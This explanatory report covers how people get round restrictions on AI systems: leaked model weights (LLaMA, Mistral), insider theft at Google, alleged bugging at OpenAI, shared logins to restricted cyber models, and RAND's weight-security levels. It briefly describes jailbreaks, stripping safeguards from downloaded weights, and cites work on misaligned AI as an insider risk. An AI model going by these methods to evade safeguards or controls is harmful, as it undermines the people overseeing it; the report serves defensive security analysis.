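# How people get round the restrictions placed on AI systems

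## What limits are placed on AI systems, and where do people come in?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) limit who may use their systems and what those systems will do. Employers add rules for their staff, and governments decide which countries may have the technology. A restriction, which many writers call a guardrail, is any technical or policy limit on who may use an AI system, what it will do for them or what it may access. Every restriction depends somewhere on people, such as the engineer who sets it up, the contractor with a password or the customer who promised not to share an account. Some of these people undo restrictions on purpose and others through carelessness. Both cause leakage, which means access, copies or uses that a restriction should have prevented.

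At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. If one in 100,000 of them sets out to break a rule, that is 7,000 people.

### A login and a copy

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Most users don't have a copy. They open an account with the provider and either type into a website or write software that sends requests to the model on the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. Anyone who has the key can use it. An agent is an AI system that carries out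 tasks with tools, such as running code or using the internet, so it needs access to more than the model, such as a company's files or a mailbox.

A thief who steals a customer's password or API key can use the model at the customer's expense, but every request still runs on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore block further requests by cancelling the key, although the thief keeps any answers already collected. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that developers of closed models can block malicious users "in theory", and the qualifier is fair because somebody must first notice the theft.

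Losing a copy of the weights is worse, because the developer loses all the powers over that copy that it has over a model it hosts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers as monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, cutting users off, improving the safeguards (the parts of a model or service that refuse or block harmful requests), and withdrawing the model. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company could not add protections or revoke an attacker's access after release.

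The same document shows how portable a model can be. The smaller of the two takes up 12.8 gibibytes, about as much as a few films, and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single specialised chip, although its training used 2.1 million hours of chip time. The most capable models are far bigger. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put their weights in the terabytes and noted that the size makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or stop. But someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent for every 750 words or so.

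By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The better known is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. A leak can't be reversed even if the police find the culprit. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, so the owner can never be sure that every copy is gone.

### Four kinds of restriction

Developers, employers and governments restrict who may hold a model's weights, who may have an account, what the model will do for a user, and what an agent may access. Each restriction depends on a different set of people.

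Access to weights ranges from one company's internal use to free download, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated and researcher-only access between the two. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft and gave everyone else API access to keep control, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Such a restriction depends on the employees and contractors who run the machines where the weights are stored. Gated access also depends on every approved researcher. RAND advises developers to reduce the number of people with access. This seems practical, because most work with a model does not require anyone to read out the full weights, and staff can use interfaces that resist copying. The model's architecture, the structure into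 which the weights fit, is much harder to keep secret because many more engineers need to know it and any of them could memorize it.

Providers decide who gets an account. Many use a country block, which refuses service to people in a given country or to companies controlled from it. They may also set a minimum age, reserve a model for approved customers, or require an identity check, in which customers prove who they are, for example with an ID document and a live photograph. Employers restrict accounts too, for example by approving one AI service for work and forbidding the rest. These restrictions depend on applicants telling the truth, customers and outside testers keeping their logins to themselves, and the provider's own support staff. They also create business for access resellers, unauthorised middlemen who pass other people's requests through accounts they control.

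Safeguards limit what a model will do for users. The developer's staff train the model to refuse some requests and build filters around it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Users try to get around safeguards, some of them with a jailbreak, an input written to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Often another business has built its own product on the model, and its engineers also help determine the limits. OpenAI warned that companies running its open-weight models may have to build extra protections to match those around its own API.

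Permissions determine which files an AI agent may open, which commands it may run, and whether it may use the internet. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* sets out ten principles for managing the risks of such access. The first is least privilege, the security rule that a program should get only the access its task requires, and the last is human oversight. Permissions depend on the engineers who configure the agent and on the users who approve its requests, sometimes without scrutiny. Many people may be involved. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes GenAI.mil, a US Department of War AI platform with over 1.3 million users, where personnel create agents with authority to work on some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

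The limits at the other three points depend largely on who holds the model's weights. Someone who has them needs no account, can remove the safeguards, and alone decides what an agent built on the model can access. If a limit fails at one of those other points, the developer can still switch something off.

### From carelessness to malice

The psychologist James Reason spent decades studying how people defeat safety arrangements, mostly in reactors, ships, railways and hospitals. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) separates errors, which he treats as problems in handling information, from violations, which he treats as problems of motivation. Slips and lapses are errors in carrying out a sound plan, caused by inattention and forgetting respectively. In a mistake, the person does exactly what they intended, but the plan was wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a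 chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, describes a slip as a departure from the person's own intention and a mistake as a departure from a suitable route to the goal.

An engineer preparing a test for an agent makes a slip if she means to connect the agent to a practice database but clicks on the live one. She has a lapse if she grants the agent a temporary permission and forgets to withdraw it. She makes a mistake if she wrongly believes that the test network has no connection to the internet. She commits a violation if she switches off the approval prompts because they slow her down, knowing that the rules require them.

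In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of the same book, Reason describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent", meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm that occasionally follows. He distinguishes four varieties. Routine violations are short cuts that nobody punishes, like the muddy track that walkers wear across a park lawn. People commit optimising violations for the thrill, or to show off a skill. Situational violations happen when the job cannot be done within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together, but some couplings were too short to fasten unless the buffers were squeezed, so the shunters stood there anyway and some of them died every year. Exceptional violations happen in novel or rare circumstances, for which people are unlikely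 to have specific training or written guidance. Reason's main example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, where the operators shut down one safety system after another in the hope of finishing a test.

Routine, optimising and situational violations all have plausible everyday counterparts in AI use: a team shares one login, a user jailbreaks a chatbot for fun, or an employee on a deadline uses an unapproved tool because the approved one cannot open a file. Reason's account of situational violations may fit best. In it, managers forbid something more after each incident while the work stays the same, until the rules permit less than the job needs. He reports that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. In a survey of about 4,000 people at an English petrochemical plant, 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers admitted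 to working from private notes.

Those figures come from trades where breaking a rule can kill the person who breaks it. Someone who lends out an AI login faces no such danger, so fear probably restrains them less.

The scale needs one more step at its far end, because Reason separates saboteurs and terrorists from ordinary violators. This step covers malicious acts, in which the person means to do harm or accepts it in order to gain something. Where an act falls on the scale affects how it can be prevented. A clearer label on the database would have helped the engineer who clicked on the wrong one, but it wouldn't stop a colleague who has read the rule and thinks it's silly.

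### What officials mean by insider risk

Security officials start instead by asking whether the person had authorised access. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have since left. An AI company's early-access customers also fit the definition. A member of the public with an ordinary account fits it only if it is read loosely, though Reason's scale still applies to that person.

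CISA defines the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce's definition of insider risk and NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat* use the same three words. *Insider Threat Mitigation* gives a definition from the National Insider Threat Task Force that applies to organisations of any kind. It lists the theft of proprietary information and technology among the harms, and model weights are plainly both. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the definition does not require malice, so the harm counts even when insiders believe they are acting rightly.

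CISA's categories don't match Reason's. The agency classes negligence as an unintentional threat, although its typical negligent insider knows the security policy and chooses to ignore it. Reason would call that a deliberate violation, because he classifies acts by whether the person intended to break the rule, while CISA goes by whether they intended harm. CISA's negligence category also groups together people who need different treatment, since its examples include both misplacing a storage device and ignoring messages to install security updates.

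CISA revised its fuller guide to insider threats in September 2026. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the additions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive. That material concerns the use of AI to fool staff, which is a different problem from staff letting an AI model out.

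### One API key, five ways to lose it

The table follows a single API key, belonging to a software company, through the whole scale.

| Kind of act | What an employee does with the key | What the employee has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Pastes it into a public file instead of the private one beside it | Storing it safely |
| Lapse | Puts it in a file for a quick test and forgets to remove it before publication | Removing it later |
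| Mistake | Publishes the project with the key inside, believing that only colleagues can see it | Sharing work with the team |
| Violation | Lends it to a friend who does not want to wait for an account | A favour that will hurt nobody |
| Malicious act | Sells it to a stranger | The money, whatever the buyer does |

These cases look much alike to the provider because each request arrives with a valid key. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-security company SailPoint, says of legitimate credentials in general that malice, a simple mistake and a hijacked account are very hard to tell apart. The same criminal may even end up with the key in every case. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* contrasts mishandled credentials, which outsiders find and exploit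 later, with a breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in which criminals bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data. The company faced a loss of $400 million.

Cancelling the key works in all five cases, but they differ in how soon anyone asks for the cancellation and in what happens next. An employee who published the key by accident has good reason to report it, if the employer doesn't punish people for admitting mistakes. The one who lent it to a friend would rather keep quiet. The seller will hide the sale and, if nobody finds out, can sell the replacement key too.

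If the employee had instead held a copy of the weights, motive would matter far less to the outcome. Once strangers have downloaded the file, an employee who leaked it by accident can't get it back by confessing the next morning, and the developer has lost as much control as if the employee had sold it.

### Lifting a restriction, and reporting wrongdoing

Restrictions also end when the people entitled to lift them do so. Before OpenAI published its open-weight models, its staff retrained the larger one to behave as an attacker might want in biology and cybersecurity. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Strangers now hold the weights, as they would after a leak, but the owner decided to release them, tested for the danger first and is responsible for the outcome. A government that relaxes a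 country block or an employer that approves a new tool is also lifting a restriction, not getting round it. A supervisor who silently tolerates violations makes punishment less likely but leaves the rule in place. Reason lists two beliefs about such tolerance among the thoughts people use to excuse their violations: that the company secretly wants the rule broken, and that managers will ignore the violation.

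Whistleblowing is harder to separate from leaking, because both can involve an employee giving a confidential document to an outsider. What the employee discloses and who receives it are better guides than motive, since the official definitions of insider risk also cover well-meaning people. An engineer who gives a regulator safety test results that her employer concealed is exposing the employer's conduct to someone with the power to act on it. Posting the model's weights on a public site gives the model to everyone, and it is difficult to think of a wrong that could be proved only that way.

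## How do model weights and secrets leave with people who were trusted with them?

Some developers give copies of a model's weights to approved outsiders, such as university researchers or early customers. The two best-known leaks of weights, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, came after the companies had shared weights in this way. The best-known cases against employees of AI companies involve documents, trade secrets and recorded conversations rather than weights.

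### Copies lent to approved outsiders

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Anyone could read the research paper, but people who wanted the weights had to apply. Meta said it would decide case by case and give access to researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, for non-commercial research only. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, and someone then suggested on Meta's own project page that the company add the link to its download instructions. Torrents let people download pieces of a large file from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

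Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but said it still thought the process balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests for copies of the model and tools for downloading it. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop.

Stricter checks on applicants might have delayed the leak, but probably not for long. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. Even an applicant with a university address and a real project can pass the file to a friend, and one person doing this is enough to cause a leak.

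In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican who led a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections", and asked how the company had assessed the risks beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA would write a fraudster's letter posing as someone's son in need of money, which OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to do. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for commercial as well as research use.

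In late January 2024 an anonymous account posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He described the file as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Quantising means rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory. He said Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers.

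Mensch did not say what form the watermark took or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. A hidden mark lets a developer prove that a leaked model is its own, and if each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked. The leaked file still runs as well as before, so a watermark helps mainly by making recipients afraid of being identified.

Both companies could still act against people they could name. Meta could refuse further models to a researcher it caught, and could sue a business that used LLaMA in breach of the licence. Mistral could end its contract with the customer or claim damages. Neither could take its model back from strangers who had downloaded it. Mensch didn't demand that Mistral's model be removed from Hugging Face, and only suggested there that the poster might consider giving credit. He had less reason to worry than a developer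 whose best model leaks, because this one was already old and Mistral had better ones on the way.

### Nineteen months at Google

The fullest public record of an insider case at an AI developer comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on clustering, which links thousands of chips so that they can train one large model. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, he began uploading files from his work laptop to a personal account on 21 May 2022. That same month he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and the government identified 2,425 of them as containing trade secrets.

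According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the secrets Ding took covered Google's specialised AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. The list does not include model weights. Ding took knowledge of how to build the machines that train models, which could help a competitor for years if the competitor had the chips and engineers to use it.

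Google failed to notice the scale of this for about 19 months. In early December 2023, its security staff spotted 66 files Ding had uploaded. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, while he was in China seeking money for his own company. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Around three weeks later, an outsider told Google about a talk Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his access to its internal network within an hour or so, and the FBI searched his house the day before he was due to fly back to China.

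At the trial, Google's security staff described the volume of data they had to monitor: their software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and another system logged about three trillion pieces of activity data. Ding's way of copying text also removed the labels that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential material. While he was abroad, he had an intern swipe his badge at the office, so Google had one record of him at work and another of his laptop connecting from China. Comparing the two would not have needed sophisticated software, but Google did not do it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That is harsh, but the company did have Ding on a video call and let him go.

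A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions and kept the others. Espionage required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient for May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files.

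Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

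Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied the documents as personal notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports their closing argument that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The Wire China confirms that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody, and a defence expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The jury still found him guilty of theft. The defence's points matter more for judging the damage, which may have been small, than for judging his guilt. Nobody outside Google seems to have received the documents, although Ding told investors that he could copy and modify what Google had built.

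When the start-up's chairman asked about confidentiality in August 2022, Ding answered that it covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. Courts may disagree, but an employer can't check what a departing engineer remembers the way it can search a laptop for files.

### Accusations that no jury has decided

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned abruptly three days later, and took secrets about xAI's Grok model to bring to OpenAI, another American company. xAI also says that he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to conceal it. Such an admission would be strong evidence, but the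 description of it comes from the company that is suing him.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, is accused of eavesdropping. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. According to the FBI's complaint, as summarised in the Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, the device was concealed with toilet paper, and investigators later found a similar one in his bag. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify him and had evidence that he meant to plant more recorders.

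Alfozan may also have used AI to prepare. According to the complaint, he used an AI agent for about a month to look for information about meeting-room calendars. He also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. If the allegation is true, he didn't have to ask colleagues, who might have wondered why he wanted to know.

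He is charged only with using a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and he has pleaded not guilty. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026), his lawyer William Pernik stresses that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

Prosecutors have made allegations that go beyond the charges. In a filing of 23 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they say that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files. These included dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which, they say, discussed "what may be trade secrets". They also say that he apparently uploaded some recordings to an online storage service and was in frequent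 contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The complaint dates the recorder behind the television to about 28 September, so if both documents are right, he must have had another way of recording earlier in the month. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone.

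Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Tse agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Jury selection should begin on 20 January 2027.

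### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could study sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of material may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search through it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed test environments) where researchers try out new models.

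In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That still points to an insider risk, because it means every employee could read those details too.

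OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, stores no model weights in its main repository, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, which suggests that the company saw a lot to fix.

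### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The weights that leaked from Meta and Mistral came from copies the companies had already handed out. In Alfozan's case, OpenAI says it has no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Hackers have come worryingly close, however. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the main code repository. They reported what they found, and OpenAI thanked them.

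The public record can't show that no theft has happened, because copying may go unnoticed and a company preparing to sell shares has little wish to announce a theft. Still, secrets might leave more often than weights, because engineers need to read documents and attend meetings to do their jobs, and the text and screenshots that Ding uploaded are far less conspicuous on a network than a leading model would be.

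### What it would take to stop an insider

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. Each level should probably stop a certain class of attacker, and RAND roughly estimates the people, time and money each class can spend on one operation.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Resources for one operation |
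|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion |

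Level 3 is the first to require protection against insiders. The higher levels require it too, because a state agency can recruit or blackmail an employee. RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

Its advice for protecting weights includes keeping all copies on a few guarded and monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running a programme against insider threats. These measures all take up working time, though they delay different people.

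When fewer people are authorised to handle model weights, everyone else has to wait longer. The delay may be slight for researchers who can run their experiments through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. It is greater for engineers who compress models or study their inner workings, because they need to work with the weights directly. If they must ask a colleague to run each job, a morning's work can take several days.

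Keeping fewer copies of the weights limits where the model can run. A developer with customers around the world wants copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies, so that it can answer quickly and keep the service running when one site fails. Confidential computing, which RAND also recommends, keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them. This better protects copies in other companies' data centres, but engineers must adapt their software to it and will find faults harder to trace.

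Monitoring uses up investigators' time and interrupts innocent people. If Google's software flagged one in every 100,000 of the company's six million daily uploads and downloads, investigators would have 60 cases a day, nearly all of them harmless. They would soon learn to close cases quickly, as Google's investigator closed Ding's. Comparing a few well-chosen records would probably work better than collecting more of them. For example, an employee's badge is rarely used in California while their laptop is in China, and checking for this doesn't slow anyone's work.

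An insider programme combines background checks, training, confidential ways to report a worry about a colleague, and rules for people who are leaving. Some of this is easy. For example, a company could restrict an employee's access on the day they give notice. Ding announced his resignation on 26 December 2023, and two days later he was still trying to open a large number of internal documents, though Google's system blocked some of them. Keeping employees' trust is harder. OpenAI said on the day of Alfozan's arrest that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and the researchers published a letter about the circumstances. Employees who see colleagues dismissed like this may handle documents more carefully, or they may stop asking questions and sharing results.

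Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. This fits their incentives, because a slower company falls further behind every week, whereas a theft may never happen or be discovered. A rule that bound all the leading developers equally would reduce that pressure.

Developers have also acknowledged limits in writing. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into effect for its most capable model. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month excluded two threats from the standard's scope. These were state programmes that specifically target the company and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. The standard therefore covered an employee in another department but not the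 people best placed to copy the weights. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend higher RAND security levels as a model's abilities become more dangerous.

### Lessons from nuclear sites

Nuclear facilities have dealt with untrustworthy insiders for much longer. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected their failures, along with some from banks, armies and bodyguards, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They write that an insider committed or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose method is known. The guide lists ten assumptions that managers should not make. The first is that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations.

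Several of Bunn and Sagan's warnings apply closely to the Google case. One is against assuming that managers will read warning signs properly. They cite Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had seen alarming behaviour, but superiors had let his career continue. Google's investigator also saw a warning sign, but chose the more familiar explanation that the employee was looking for a new job. People who deal with dozens of job-hunters for every thief will tend to make the same assumption.

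Staff do not always follow security rules. Ding's intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google told them to return to the office. This was a routine violation in Reason's sense. They presumably thought they were only evading an unpopular attendance rule, but they also made the badge records useless for security.

Bunn and Sagan advise against relying on any single protection, including a rule that two people must act together. In 2004 robbers in Belfast took about £26 million from the Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. The gang kidnapped members of both managers' families. A developer that requires two engineers to approve any copying of weights is safer from a greedy employee acting alone, but not from a gang or government willing to threaten both engineers.

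The comparison with nuclear sites fails when it comes to discovering a theft and recovering what was taken. A plant can weigh its uranium and find that some is missing, though measurement error may hide small losses. Police can seize stolen material and return it. Neither method works for a copied file. Prevention therefore matters more for weights than for uranium, even though the guide warns managers against concentrating on prevention alone.

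### Vetting by background and by nationality

The case for looking into employees' backgrounds is that a few people at an AI developer can do enormous damage, and some of them may have debts, past frauds or hidden business interests. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the future of AI written after he left OpenAI, Aschenbrenner went much further, calling for extreme vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and even limits on researchers' freedom to leave. He expects AI to decide the balance of power between states, and if he is right, the security of an ordinary software company is too weak.

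A background check at hiring would have found little on Ding. He joined Google in 2019 after a sound career, and the recruiter who introduced him to Chinese companies first wrote to him in August 2020. Bunn and Sagan argue that background checks in general have this limit, because people change after they are hired and honest people can be coerced. A developer's vetting also doesn't cover its customers' staff, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Mistral's model.

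Vetting by nationality is more contentious. Its supporters can argue that even a loyal employee may be a risk, because a foreign government may threaten relatives who live under its control. Bunn and Sagan discuss a case that seems to favour rules about groups. In 1984 Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, sent the army into the Sikhs' holiest shrine. Officials then removed her Sikh bodyguards, but she insisted on having them back. A few months after the assault, two Sikh bodyguards murdered her. Keeping Sikh guards away from her would have stopped those two men, but that rule would have applied to only a handful of posts at a moment of acute danger, and she could easily have replaced the guards.

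An AI developer that excluded foreigners would lose a large part of its staff. MacroPolo, an American research group, used papers accepted at a major conference in 2022 to trace where leading AI researchers took their first degrees. Among those working at US institutions, 38 per cent had studied in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Excluding the first group would deprive US institutions of more than a third of these researchers, and many would go to work for the country's rivals.

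Another objection is fairness. Pernik said of Alfozan's case that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything", and that American law protects people from discrimination based on national origin. The Wire China recalls a similar US government effort, the China Initiative, under which prosecutors pursued academics of Chinese origin in a series of mostly failed cases before the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Such suspicion may even weaken security, because an engineer approached by a foreign official is less likely to tell her employer if she expects to become a suspect.

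Nationality is also a poor measure of whether a foreign government could pressure an employee, which is the danger that supporters of nationality checks describe. An American citizen with parents in Beijing or Riyadh is as open to pressure as a foreign colleague with parents there, but would pass a passport check. For security clearances, the US government examines each applicant's relatives and financial interests abroad. However, it generally grants clearances only to citizens, so a company that adopted the whole system would still be screening by nationality.

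A better approach is to ask everyone in a sensitive post, every year, about outside jobs, investments and foreign contacts, and to check some of the answers. Ding told Google's investigator that he had no other job. Less than two weeks earlier, in late November, the Chinese investment firm backing him had published an article presenting him as the founder of his own company.

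## How do outsiders reach a model reserved for approved users?

Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved some of their models' cybersecurity abilities for customers they have checked. An outsider who would fail the checks can get in by sharing the login of someone who passed them or by using a customer's lost API key. A small group reportedly got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a shared login on the day the company announced it. Lost keys are far more common and mostly belong to ordinary customers.

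### Why developers hold some models back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in tests, the model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working programs to exploit them. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a safeguard that makes the model refuse to look for flaws obstructs defenders as well as attackers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for general release.

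Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scheme for giving the model to defenders first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They use the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud services, so they don't need a copy of the weights. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200 and reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

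The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. A leak therefore shortens a head start that was already temporary. The short head start is also a reason to admit more defenders quickly, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. But every organisation it admits adds people who might share a login.

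### How applicants get approved

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described two levels above ordinary use of its GPT-5.5 model. The first relaxed the safeguards for most defensive work. The second gave access to a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to wider security, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

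Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers and covers newer Mythos models as well as less powerful ones. Individuals must pass an identity check, and an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

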